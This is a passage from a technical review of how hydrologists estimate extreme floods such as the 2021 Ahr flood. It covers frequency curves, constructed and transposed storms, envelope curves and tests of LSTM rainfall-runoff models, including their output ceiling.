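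Klemeš, who proposed the differential split-sample test, criticised this kind of extrapolation in two papers published in 2000. He argued that ordinary floods largely determine the shape of a fitted curve but carry little information about the conditions that produce rare ones. In his view, more elaborate statistics could not fix this, and better estimates would have to come from knowledge of the physical processes. The Ahr fits his description closely, as Vorogushyn and colleagues report that the many smaller floods dominated their extended series so strongly that the curve still missed the largest ones.

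More evidence about past floods helps, but it does not settle the shape of the flood-frequency curve. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr river reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* describes layers of sediment left by the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and by an unknown one from about the sixth century. Officials have since raised the 100-year flow at Altenahr to 500 m³/s. The flood engineer Holger Schüttrumpf still sees no effective flood protection in the valley and considers another flood like that of 2021 certain, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Auswirkungen einer Flut wären heute noch die gleichen* (2026).

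### Building a larger storm

Another approach is to construct a storm larger than any the catchment has had and run it through a river model. This simulates a flood without extending a curve of past floods.

Engineers who design dams whose failure would kill many people often use the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration. To estimate it, a meteorologist starts with the largest storms observed in the region that could have struck the catchment. For each storm, the meteorologist estimates how much water a column of the air feeding it held, and the most a column could hold at that place and season, based on the highest humidity on record. The storm's rain is then multiplied by the ratio of the second amount to the first. If a storm dropped 150 mm from air that held 30 mm of water, and the moistest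 air on record held 42 mm, the ratio is 1.4 and the enlarged storm brings 210 mm. The meteorologist draws a curve above the results for all the storms, and a river model converts the rain into a "probable maximum flood".

The main objection is that this procedure doesn't find a physical limit. It scales up the rainfall of recorded storms for extra moisture alone, and a future storm might turn its moisture into rain more efficiently than any of them. The result also has no probability attached, so a dam owner can't compare the remaining risk with other risks. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies recommended defining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded, rather than as an upper limit. Meteorologists would eventually estimate that depth with fine-scale climate models.

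Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*, provide some evidence on whether rain increases in proportion to moisture. They simulated the 2021 storm again with the air up to 2°C colder and up to 3°C warmer. Average rainfall over the area changed by 7 to 9% per degree, close to the 7% per degree increase in the water vapour that air can hold. In a separate set of climate simulations, more intense rain increased by up to 10% per degree, so scaling by moisture alone may somewhat underestimate rain in the heaviest storms. When they ran the altered storms through a model of the Ahr, 2°C of warming brought 18% more rain and raised the flood peak at Altenahr by 39%. On ground this wet, most of the additional rain runs off, so an error in the constructed storm becomes a larger error in the flood.

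Moving a real storm requires fewer assumptions about the atmosphere. The hydrologist starts with hourly maps of the rain that fell, made from gauge and radar data. They shift the maps until the heaviest rain lies over the catchment of interest, then run the river model with the shifted rain.

Berkler and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the storm had centred on the Nette, the next river south-east of the Ahr. On 14 July 2021 the Nette catchment received 45 mm of rain, against 96 mm on the part of the Ahr catchment in the same state. At the Nettegut gauge, which drains 368 square kilometres, the river peaked at 109 m³/s, already a 230-year flood by the local record. The Ahr at Altenahr produced 1.0 to 1.3 m³/s per square kilometre. If the Nette had responded to the centre of the storm as the Ahr did, its peak would have been about 370 to 490 m³/s. A proper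 calculation would use a model of the Nette with its own soils and slopes.

The chief objection to this method is that the landscape partly determined the storm's location. Air rising over the uplands of western Germany helped produce the rain of 14 July, so the same storm could not have occurred unchanged over a plain. Meteorologists therefore move storms only within a region where they judge that similar weather could form, and the choice of boundary can determine the result.

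Hydrologists can find extreme storms in climate model simulations instead of constructing them by hand. A research centre runs a model many times for the present climate from slightly different starting conditions. The weather in the runs soon diverges, because the atmosphere is predictable for only about two weeks. Each simulated year is therefore another year that could have happened, and the hydrologist searches them all for the heaviest rain. Ludwig and colleagues used a set of about 12,500 simulated years, named LAERTES-EU. A 70-year record has a 7% chance of including a 1,000-year rainfall, whereas 12,500 years should include 12 or 13. Compared with the simulations, curves fitted to observed rain alone substantially underestimated the amounts to expect at long return periods.

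In 2017, UK Met Office researchers used a similar method, which they called UNSEEN. They estimated a 7% chance each winter that south-east England would have a month wetter than any in its record for that time of year.

The model's errors affect every simulated year, so running it for longer doesn't remove them. LAERTES-EU produces more rain than actually falls, so its users correct it against observations, which contain few extremes. Each grid cell is 25 km wide and covers 625 square kilometres, nearly as much as the whole catchment above Altenahr, so the model can't represent an intense storm over one side valley. Models with cells under 3 km wide simulate heavy rain much better but need far more computing power.

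### Floods borrowed from similar rivers

A flood that is unprecedented on one river may have happened on a similar river. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023), in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, tested how well floods on similar rivers help anticipate such events, using yearly peak flows from 8,023 European gauges between 1810 and 2021. The records averaged 51 years.

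They first picked out 510 floods since 2000, on 498 catchments, that would have surprised people who knew only the local record. Each was a strong outlier among that river's yearly peaks, and its return period, on a curve fitted to the local record, was at least three times that of the second-largest flood. For each one they then selected "donor" catchments in the same climatic region. Donors had to resemble the target river in area, in average yearly flood and in how much the floods varied from year to year. The selection used only data from before the megaflood and ignored outliers. The largest floods on the donor rivers define an envelope, a line above every flood observed in the group:

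$$\log q = a + b \log A$$

Here $A$ is the catchment area and $q$ is the peak flow per square kilometre. The slope $b$ comes from the whole climatic region, and $a$ is just large enough that no donor flood lies above the line.

The megaflood that followed stayed below the envelope in 95.5% of cases. In tests on an earlier and a later 30-year period, the figures were 92% and 93.7%. For the Ahr, the method found 590 donor catchments. The largest donor floods had occurred on rivers such as the Timiș in Romania, the Freiberger Mulde in eastern Germany and the Maritsa in Bulgaria. The envelope for Altenahr was 1.57 m³/s per square kilometre, or about 1,170 m³/s, several times the official extreme flow. All the floods that set it had occurred before 2021. Using floods on other rivers to estimate how large a flood on the Ahr could be is close to the reasoning behind training one neural network on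 many rivers.

A high enough envelope will contain almost any flood, so the 95.5% has to be judged alongside the envelope's height. In the three cases Bertola and colleagues describe in detail, the Ahr, the Kamp in Austria and the Derwent in England, the envelope was about twice the flood that occurred. Only 9.6% of the megafloods were between 75% and 150% of their envelope. The method estimates a plausible worst case but not its probability. Bertola and colleagues consider the values too large for designing most flood defences, but recommend them for emergency planning and for checking very large dams.

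Their figure for the Ahr also depends on a peak of 0.80 m³/s per square kilometre, or about 600 m³/s, which is lower than the state's estimate of 750 to 1,000 m³/s. The state's range still lies under the envelope, but the top of Roggenkamp and Herget's first reconstructed range, 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s, is slightly above it.

### No measured flow to compare with

Constructed storms, like design storms, can show that a model is implausible but not how accurate a plausible model is. For example, if two models predict peaks of 700 and 1,100 m³/s on the Ahr from the same storm, both peaks lie under the envelope of flood peaks for similar rivers, and there is no gauge reading to compare them with because the storm never happened.

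Parts of the calculation can still be compared with observations. Vorogushyn and colleagues used a model of the Ahr valley floor to simulate a flood that had the estimated 1804 peak and rose and fell like the 2016 flood. The simulated flood covered almost the same area as the 2021 flood. In a related study, the same model matched the 2021 flood marks very well once the water level at Altenahr included the effect of the blocked bridges. These comparisons support the model that spreads water across the valley, but they do not test the earlier step from rain to river flow.

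The step from rain to river flow is hard to check for the 2021 flood because the gauge was lost before the peak. Berkler and colleagues had to estimate the flow from flood marks, simulations and the rise of the Rhine downstream. Published estimates for Altenahr range from about 600 to 1,200 m³/s, so a river model could turn the measured rain into any flow in that range and still agree with one of them.

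## Withholding the largest floods from training in US catchments

Withholding real floods from training lets researchers check a model against measured floods, which they can't do with constructed storms. Gauges in the United States have recorded hundreds of very large floods. Frame and colleagues published the first such test of modern neural networks in 2022, and much of the later debate about learned river models starts from it. They corrected the paper in January 2023 because an error in their code had mixed up the training and test data.

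### The 2022 experiment

Frame and colleagues used 498 of the 671 US catchments in CAMELS, a public data set of daily weather and flow for catchments where people have altered the flow relatively little. They left out catchments larger than 2,000 square kilometres and those whose area was in doubt. The experiment therefore doesn't cover large rivers or rivers with big reservoirs.

Frame and colleagues divided each river's record into water years, which start on 1 October so that most of a winter's snow melts in the same year it falls. They gave each year a return period based on its highest flow. Years that peaked at or below a 5-year flood could be used for training, and years with larger peaks between 1996 and 2014 were used for testing. Because an LSTM uses a full year of weather to simulate each day, they also removed the year before each withheld year from training. In reply to a referee,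 Frame said they had chosen the 5-year threshold before running any experiment, to avoid biasing the result.

Frame and colleagues compared four models. The LSTM and a water-conserving variant with half as many memory cells were each trained on all the catchments at once. The Sacramento model, a conceptual model, was calibrated separately for each river on the same years. The researchers could not recalibrate the process-based US National Water Model, so they used its existing simulations. Government staff had calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, five of the 19 test years, without leaving out any floods.

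Both networks learned by minimising a version of NSE that gives every river a similar weight:

$$\mathrm{NSE}^* = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(\hat{y}_n - y_n)^2}{(s_b+\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_n$ and $y_n$ are the simulated and observed flows on day $n$, $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the flow on river $b$, $B$ is the number of rivers, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A 10 mm error counts 25 times as much on a river with a standard deviation of 2 mm as on one with a standard deviation of 10 mm. Without this scaling, the wettest rivers would dominate training.

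The 1996–2014 data contain 7,589 yearly peaks. Of these, 5,969 had return periods of 5 years or less, 1,260 had return periods of 5 to 25 years, 185 had 25 to 50 years, 91 had 50 to 100 years, and 84 had more than 100 years.

For comparison, Frame and colleagues also ran an ordinary split, training the models on 1981–1995 without removing the largest floods. In this test, the LSTM had the lowest average peak error in every return-period class and Sacramento the highest. All four models' errors grew as the floods became rarer. In the withheld-flood test, as published in 2022, the LSTM was best for floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years and above 100 years, and the National Water Model was slightly better from 25 to 100 years. Sacramento's accuracy fell faster than that of either neural network as floods became rarer. Frame and colleagues concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect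 learned models to become unreliable in extreme events.

The paper shows peak errors by class only in charts, but it prints median scores over whole years:

| | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento | National Water Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary split** | | | | |
| NSE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Error in the highest 2% of flows | −7% | −13% | −16% | −13% |
| **Withheld-flood years (2022 version)** | | | | |
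| NSE | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Error in the highest 2% of flows | −17% | −24% | −31% | −20% |
| Error in timing of peaks (days) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Every model had a higher NSE in the withheld years than in the ordinary test, but also underestimated the highest flows by more. NSE compares a model's predictions with the observed mean, which is easier to beat in a flood year because flow varies more.

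### An LSTM that conserves water

A plain LSTM doesn't keep track of the water it drops from its memory. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the network so that its cells hold millimetres of water. Each day it computes

$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1-o_t)\odot m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rain or snow and $c_{t-1}$ is the water left in each cell from the day before. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells, and $i_t$ divides the new rain or snow among them. The fraction of its water that each cell releases is $o_t$, the water released is $h_t$, and the water that stays behind is $c_t$. The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Temperature, sunshine and the description of the catchment affect only these shares and never add to the water.

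The shares in $i_t$ add up to 1, and so does each column of $R_t$, so neither step can create or destroy water. It follows that at any time $\tau$, the stored water equals the initial amount plus all rain minus all releases:

$$\sum_k c_k^{\tau} = \sum_k c_k^{0} + \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} x^t - \sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\sum_k h_k^t$$

Real catchments also lose water to the air and to deep groundwater, and the data include no measurements of these losses. Frame and colleagues therefore set aside one cell as a "trash cell", whose releases don't count as river flow. An invented example with three cells and 40 mm of rain shows one day's calculation:

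| Water (mm) | Cell A | Cell B | Trash cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from yesterday | 50 | 100 | 10 | 160 |
| After a tenth of cell A's water moves to cell B | 45 | 105 | 10 | 160 |
| After the rain is shared out | 60 | 120 | 20 | 200 |
| Released today | 24 | 12 | 10 | 46 |
| Left for tomorrow | 36 | 108 | 10 | 154 |

The river receives the 36 mm that cells A and B release, and the other 10 mm stands for evaporation and other losses.

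Hoedt and colleagues found good evidence that conserving mass helps a network predict beyond its training data, at least in arithmetic. They trained networks to add two selected numbers from a list of 100, each between 0 and 0.5. When the numbers ranged up to 5, the mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 21.4 for the plain one. With 1,000 numbers instead of 100, the errors were 0.009 and 0.727. On US rivers, they reported that the mass-conserving LSTM was the most accurate model yet for peak flows.

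### Why conservation didn't help with floods

Frame and colleagues expected the mass-conserving network to do better when rain exceeded anything in its training data, because it has to store or release the extra water. Unlike a plain LSTM, it also has no fixed limit on the flow it can predict, since its output depends on how much water it holds. But it did worse than the plain LSTM in the withheld-flood years, both in NSE and on the highest 2% of flows. The difference varied a lot with the test period. On the years Hoedt and colleagues had used, 1989 to 1999, the mass-conserving network was slightly better on the highest flows, underestimating them by 17% compared with 18% for the plain LSTM. Frame and colleagues think this variation may explain why the two studies disagree.

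One possible reason is that measured inflows and outflows of water don't balance. Frame told the referees that an exact water balance is impossible in a real catchment, because water crosses its boundaries underground and people move water in and out. Rainfall data also have errors. If the data show 100 mm for a storm that dropped 130 mm, a plain LSTM can learn to correct for the shortfall, but a mass-conserving one can't add the missing 30 mm. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) examined this idea with two rainfall data sets that disagree about the long-term total.

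Their more general argument in 2022 was that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better solution within that set. They cite a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Hoedt and colleagues quote the same paper in support of constraints, because Mitchell held that a learner can't generalise beyond its data without some prior assumptions. The two readings are compatible. Many functions fit the small floods about equally well but differ on the large ones, so a constraint could help if it rules out those that predict large floods badly.

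This constraint requires the total to balance, but the network learns from small floods what share of the rain goes to the trash cell, and that share may be wrong for a large flood. The conceptual models had a similar weakness in the Millennium Drought.

The mass-conserving LSTM still outscored Sacramento, which also conserves water. Frame and colleagues infer that bad rainfall data can't fully explain the errors of traditional models, and that much of the error comes from the models' equations for how water moves. The experiment supports this only in part, since the network had data from 498 rivers and Sacramento was calibrated on one river at a time.

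### The 2023 correction

The code that divided the data into water years swapped the day and month, so it started each one on 10 January instead of 1 October. Each block of data therefore straddled two water years, and a flood could end up in the training data because its block carried the return period of a different, quieter year. *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) does not report how many floods this affected.

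They also corrected their description of the training data. They had written that the models trained on every year with a peak at or below the 5-year level, but the models trained on only the first 13 such years after 1981 for each river, at most 6,474 catchment-years in total.

With the corrected split, the three models that Frame and colleagues had fitted themselves (the two LSTMs and Sacramento) lost accuracy at similar rates as floods became rarer. The National Water Model did better than all three on the 360 floods above the 25-year level.

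| Return period of the flood | Lowest peak error in 2022 | Lowest peak error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 years | LSTM | Not stated |
| 25 to 50 years | National Water Model, slightly | National Water Model |
| 50 to 100 years | National Water Model, slightly | National Water Model |
| More than 100 years | LSTM | National Water Model |

The National Water Model's good scores don't show that process-based models extrapolate better, because its calibration years fall within the test period and could have included some of the same floods. Frame and colleagues describe its results as a reference, not a formal part of the experiment. A fair comparison would require recalibrating the model without the large floods.

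The correction replaces two charts from the withheld-flood test, one showing peak errors by return period and an appendix chart showing nine other scores by return period. The error did not affect the ordinary split. The correction does not reissue the table of median scores, although the withheld-flood part of that table used the same faulty split. The NSE values of 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.77 for the mass-conserving LSTM, along with the figures for the highest 2% of flows, therefore still come from the uncorrected data and should be treated as provisional.

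Both LSTMs still beat Sacramento on all nine scores in every return-period class, so there is still no sign that learned models fail faster than a conceptual model. But Frame and colleagues no longer claim, as they did in 2022, that Sacramento deteriorates faster in the withheld-flood test. They now describe the models' similar decline in that test as consistent with the ordinary split, although in 2022 they wrote that Sacramento's performance on the ordinary split fell substantially for rarer floods while the LSTM's did not.

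The finding about conservation is also weaker than it was, because the main evidence for it was the gap between the two LSTMs in the withheld-flood years. In the ordinary split, the mass-conserving LSTM still underestimated the highest flows by 13%, compared with 7% for the plain one, and had higher peak errors in every class. This partly supports the finding by showing a disadvantage on high flows in general, but not specifically on floods larger than those in training.

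### How unfamiliar the withheld floods were

Because the LSTM trained on all the rivers together, a flood withheld from one river may be no larger than flows in the training data from another. Suppose a wet coastal river produces 60 mm of runoff in a day during an ordinary winter, and a dry inland river produces 30 mm in its 100-year flood. Even with the inland flood withheld, runoff of 30 mm a day is common in the training data because of the coastal river. The network may still get the inland flood wrong if it doesn't apply what it learned from one river to the other. But simulating that flood well would show that the network can transfer patterns between rivers, not necessarily that it can simulate a flow larger than any in its training data.

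Sacramento was calibrated on one river at a time, while the LSTM was trained on many, so the test compares two ways of using data as well as two kinds of model. In practice this is a legitimate advantage for the LSTM, since forecasters can also train on many rivers.

The class of a flood also depends on its highest instantaneous flow, while the models simulate daily averages. A cloudburst over a small catchment can raise the river to a 100-year peak for two hours while the daily average is much less unusual. Some of the 84 rarest floods may therefore have been closer to the training data than their return periods suggest.

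How far the test floods exceed the training floods also matters. Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted two flood-frequency curves at Altenahr, and both give a 5-year flood of nearly 120 m³/s. The 100-year flood is 1.9 times that size on the curve from the gauge record alone and 2.7 times on the curve that includes historical floods. The July 2021 flood was more than six times the size of the 5-year flood. A model trained on floods up to the 5-year level could pass a test on floods up to the 100-year level and still fail on one as large as that of July 2021.

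### One network for many rivers

Hydrologists have separately tested whether training on floods from other rivers helps. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, compared one LSTM trained on 531 CAMELS catchments with 531 separate LSTMs, each trained on a single catchment and tuned for it. They used about ten years of data for training and another ten for testing, and repeated everything ten times with different random starting values.

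The pooled network was more accurate overall, whereas two traditional models, one conceptual and one process-based, did better when other research groups calibrated them on one river at a time. Kratzert and colleagues then divided the catchments at random into groups of different sizes and trained a network on each group. Median NSE rose with group size up to the full 531 catchments, so adding more would probably improve it further.

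Networks trained on catchments from the same region, or with similar climate, soil and terrain, did better than networks trained on random groups of the same size. None matched the network trained on all the catchments. That network did not do best on every river, though, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict where it would do worse.

Training on many rivers together raises a network's prediction ceiling, the highest flow it can output, which depends on the flows in the training data. Across all 531 rivers in the test years, 10 daily flows exceeded the ceiling of the pooled network, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-river networks. This is strong evidence that diverse data make high outputs possible, but weaker evidence that the outputs are right, since a network with a high ceiling can still underestimate a particular flood.

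Kratzert and colleagues called training on a single river a common mistake, and found it in 122 of the 150 papers they surveyed. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues replied in *Does Multiple Basin Training Strategy Guarantee Superior Machine Learning Performance* that 108 of the 109 single-river papers that reported an NSE had scored above 0.5, a common threshold for an acceptable model. Those scores show that the single-river models were usable, but a pooled model might still have done better on the same rivers.

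In their own, more informative experiment, they trained LSTMs separately at 609 sites around the world and compared them with Google's global model, trained on 5,680 catchments. Both used the same source of weather data and were tested on 2014 to 2020. The global model was best at 329 sites, and a single-river model was best at the other 280 (46%).

That comparison favours the single-river approach, because Tran and colleagues trained five versions at each site and counted the best one after seeing the test results. Each version on its own lost to the global model at most sites. But the team didn't tune its networks, so better single-river models are possible.

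The flood comparison covered 5,357 events with peaks in the top 1% of each river's flows. The global model underestimated these peaks by 45% on average, and the five single-river versions underestimated them by 44 to 53%, with the smallest error from the version trained only on high flows. Training on thousands of rivers helped very little for these floods, and all of the models would have given poor warnings.

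Tran and colleagues also compared published results for 32 US rivers:

| Median NSE on 32 US rivers | All days | High-flow events |
|---|---|---|
| Google's global model | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| LSTMs trained on one river each | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LSTM trained on 531 US catchments | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The global model used coarser weather data than the other two, so its lower scores don't show that training on more rivers reduces accuracy. The two US rows come from Kratzert and colleagues' experiment and share the same weather data, and the pooled network clearly performs better in that comparison. Tran and colleagues conclude that good local data can help more than a large number of catchments. They add that CAMELS contains mostly natural rivers, whereas people have altered about two-thirds of rivers worldwide, and that global data sets lack records of how reservoirs operate. Their results cast doubt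 on whether pooling always works best, but they don't justify training on one river when comparable data exist for hundreds.

### Discarding floods that forecasters know about

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) withhold the largest floods from training as a stress test. They acknowledge that nobody running a flood warning service would do this, and say that in practice modellers should train on every flood they have.

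Withholding the largest floods from training also removes other data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues ran this test on 531 catchments, mainly to evaluate hybrid models. They classified the years by daily flow and dropped the 13-year limit. Of their 18,054 catchment-years, 9,489 went into training, 3,429 went into testing, and 5,136 served only as buffers between the two. The models learned from about half of the available data, and might have done better with the rest even if it contained no large floods.

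Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' results broadly agree with the corrected version of Frame and colleagues' test. Over all the test years, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for HBV, a conceptual model calibrated on each river. The LSTM's advantage in peak error was small for floods up to the 25-year level and mostly disappeared above the 100-year level. For the rarest floods, the typical peak error was close to 60% for every model, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that no model reproduced these floods satisfactorily.

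An error of 60% overstates how badly a model would do in operational use if it had been trained on the floods that the test withholds. But even in Frame and colleagues' ordinary split, which doesn't withhold the largest floods, every model's average peak error rose with the return period of the flood. The training data in that split covered 15 years on 498 rivers and should have included about 75 floods above the 100-year level.

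## Artificial storms in Switzerland and the ceiling on LSTM forecasts

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by running trained LSTMs on design storms with return periods of up to 300 years, rather than by withholding the largest floods from training. The predicted flows stayed far below the largest floods in the training data, partly because the network's equations impose a ceiling on its predictions.

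### From a day's weather to a flow

An LSTM's memory is a list of cells, each holding one number. On day $t$ the network combines the weather and the catchment description, $x_t$, with the memory from the day before, $c_{t-1}$, and the hidden values from the day before, $h_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
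o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$, which then stay the same for every day and river. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

The forget gate $f_t$ is the share of each cell's previous value that is kept each day. At 0.99, 40% of the value is left after 90 days, enough to track a snowpack. At 0.1, 90% of it is gone by the next day. The cell input $g_t$ is the new information, and the input gate $i_t$ is the share of it that enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell shows up in that day's hidden value. A cell can therefore store information about snow through the winter with its output gate almost closed, then affect the forecast when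 the gate opens in spring.

If a cell holds 1.0, with $f_t = 0.9$, $i_t = 0.5$, $g_t = 0.8$ and $o_t = 0.7$, its new value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. The hidden value is 0.7 × $\tanh(1.3)$ = 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60.

A final layer multiplies each hidden value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. Modellers usually train on flows from which they have subtracted the mean and which they have divided by the standard deviation, so the last step reverses that scaling:

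$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k h_{k,t}, \qquad \hat{Q}_t = \bar{Q} + s\,\hat{y}_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells, $w_k$ the weight of cell $k$ in the final layer, and $\bar{Q}$ and $s$ the mean and standard deviation of the training flows.

### Why there is a highest possible flow

A hidden value is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The product $w_k h_{k,t}$ therefore can't exceed the absolute value of $w_k$. Kratzert and colleagues add up these largest possible contributions to get the ceiling, which on the scale of the flows is

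$$\hat{Q}_{\max} = \bar{Q} + s\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} |w_k|\right)$$

Suppose a network has three cells with weights 0.5, −0.8 and 1.2 and a bias of 0.1, and that the training flows have a mean of 2 mm a day and a standard deviation of 5 mm a day. The absolute weights add up to 2.5, the bias brings the total to 2.6, and the ceiling is 2 + 5 × 2.6 = 15 mm a day. The forecast comes close to this ceiling only if the hidden values are near 1, −1 and 1 on the same day. If they are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.8, the forecast is 11.2 mm a day.

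The formula for the ceiling doesn't include the weather, so the ceiling is a fixed number once training ends. A network trained on many rivers has the same ceiling, in millimetres a day, on all of them. During training, the weights in the final layer can grow as much as fitting the data requires, which is why diverse training data raise the ceiling.

Only ten of about 1.9 million daily flows exceeded the ceiling of Kratzert and colleagues' pooled US network, but by definition they are among the largest floods in the data.

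### 201 storms replaced

Baste and colleagues trained on daily data from 196 Swiss catchments from October 1995 to September 2005, and tested on October 2010 to September 2015. They averaged the predictions of five LSTMs with 64 cells each, which differed only in their random starting values, and compared them with a hybrid model based on HBV. On the real weather of the test years, the LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79. HBV on its own, calibrated separately for each river, reached 0.64.

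The design storms came from MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, which estimates extreme rainfall at more than 300 stations. These estimates hold only at the station itself, so Baste and colleagues kept the 25 catchments with a station inside the boundary or within 2.5 km of it. In these catchments, they selected the days of the test period with rain in the top 0.5%, which gave 201 real storms of 34 to 139 mm in a day. They replaced each one with design storms lasting one, three or five days, with return periods of 50, 100 or 300 years, and spread the rain of the longer storms evenly over the days. The wetness of the ground before the real storms varied, so the artificial ones also started from a range of conditions.

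The five LSTMs had an average ceiling of 73 mm a day. Flows were higher on 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total. The largest was 183 mm, on the Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland that flooded in August 2005. A flow of 73 mm a day is equivalent to 0.84 m³/s from every square kilometre, or about 630 m³/s on the Ahr at Altenahr, for a whole day, so the ceiling matters most in small, steep catchments, where most of a storm's water can leave within the day.

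The LSTMs didn't even reach 73 mm a day. Their highest output was 60 mm a day, from a storm of 304 mm in one day on the catchment above Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 mm a day for three and for five days in a row, and the output still didn't go above 60 mm. Those storms are far beyond anything realistic, since the wettest year on record anywhere in Switzerland brought 4,173 mm.

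This is partly a failure to fit the training data rather than to extrapolate beyond it. Each network had processed the Chli Schliere flood in all 20 passes through the training data. Baste and colleagues suggest several reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. Floods this large are very rare in the data, rainfall and flow measurements contain errors, and the mean squared error can lead a model to underestimate rare outliers. The network may also need to learn a quite different relation between rain and flow when a catchment switches from draining mostly underground to draining mostly over the surface, and learning it could reduce accuracy on ordinary days.

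### A shrinking share of the rain

The clearest sign of trouble is how little the LSTM's flow grows as the storm gets larger. Baste and colleagues report the change in one-day storms between the 50-year and the 300-year level:

| One-day storms | Rain | LSTM peak | Hybrid peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three storms with the highest runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The highest-runoff storm in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

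Suppose a 50-year storm brings 100 mm of rain and the model predicts a peak flow of 40 mm a day, or 40% of the rain. A 300-year storm with 39% more rain brings 139 mm. If the predicted peak rises by 6%, it reaches 42.4 mm a day, or 31% of the rain. With the hybrid's 51% rise, it would reach 60.4 mm a day, or 43% of the rain.

A falling share of runoff is hard to justify physically, because the ground absorbs less of each additional millimetre of rain as it fills. Baste and colleagues accept that some real catchments may respond less and less to additional rain, for instance because a wide flood plain can hold back water and flatten the peak. But they consider a rising or constant share the reasonable starting assumption, and the LSTM departed from it mainly on the rivers that respond most strongly to rain.

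The hybrid's behaviour is more plausible, but the experiment can't show that it is accurate. Its flow grows almost in proportion to the rain because its equations release water from each store in proportion to what the store holds. Baste and colleagues expect real catchments to respond more steeply than that in extreme storms. The hybrid's highest output, 144 mm a day, was below the largest flood in the training data. On the 201 real storms, with the rain unchanged, the LSTM had the smaller typical error, 1.08 mm a day against 1.22. On rivers where little rain becomes runoff, the LSTM often gave higher flows than the hybrid, and its flow flattened less.

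### Gates that stop responding before the memory is full

Kratzert and colleagues had traced the limit to the $\tanh$ applied to the memory. As a cell's value $c_t$ grows, $\tanh(c_t)$ approaches 1, so more rain hardly changes the hidden value. If this were the whole explanation, nearly all the cells should be at their limit during an extreme storm.

Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when $\tanh(c_t)$ was at least 0.9 in absolute value, which means a cell number beyond 1.47 in either direction. On the real storms, between 19% and 58% of the 64 cells were already saturated. These are the counts for 300-year storms in three catchments, with the highest and lowest of the five networks:

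| Saturated cells out of 64 | One-day storm | Three-day storm | Five-day storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andermatt | 26 to 34 | 43 to 45 | not reported |
| Pollegio-Campagna | 26 to 32 | 40 to 50 | 45 to 51 |
| Magliaso-Ponte | 37 to 48 | 44 to 51 | 43 to 51 |

The one-day counts were nearly the same for 50-year storms, and 1,000 mm of rain in a single day didn't fill the LSTM's memory either. At least a quarter of the cells still had room when the forecast had almost stopped rising, so something other than full memory cells was limiting it.

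The signal can also be lost on its way into the cell, because both $i_t$ and $g_t$ level off as their inputs grow and their product is always smaller than 1 in size. An empty cell can therefore hold less than 1 after one day of rain, however heavy, and $\tanh(1)$ is only 0.76. After two such days it could hold nearly 2, and $\tanh(2)$ is 0.96.

A gate can also close as rain increases. Consider an invented cell in which rain of $P$ millimetres gives a cell input of $\tanh(0.02P)$ and an input gate of $\sigma(4 - 0.04P)$:

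| Rain in a day (mm) | Cell input | Input gate | Added to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Such a cell could be useful on ordinary days but not respond at all to a 300 mm storm. If the gate's weight on rain were positive instead, the gate would open fully and the cell would receive the same signal from 200 mm as from 300 mm.

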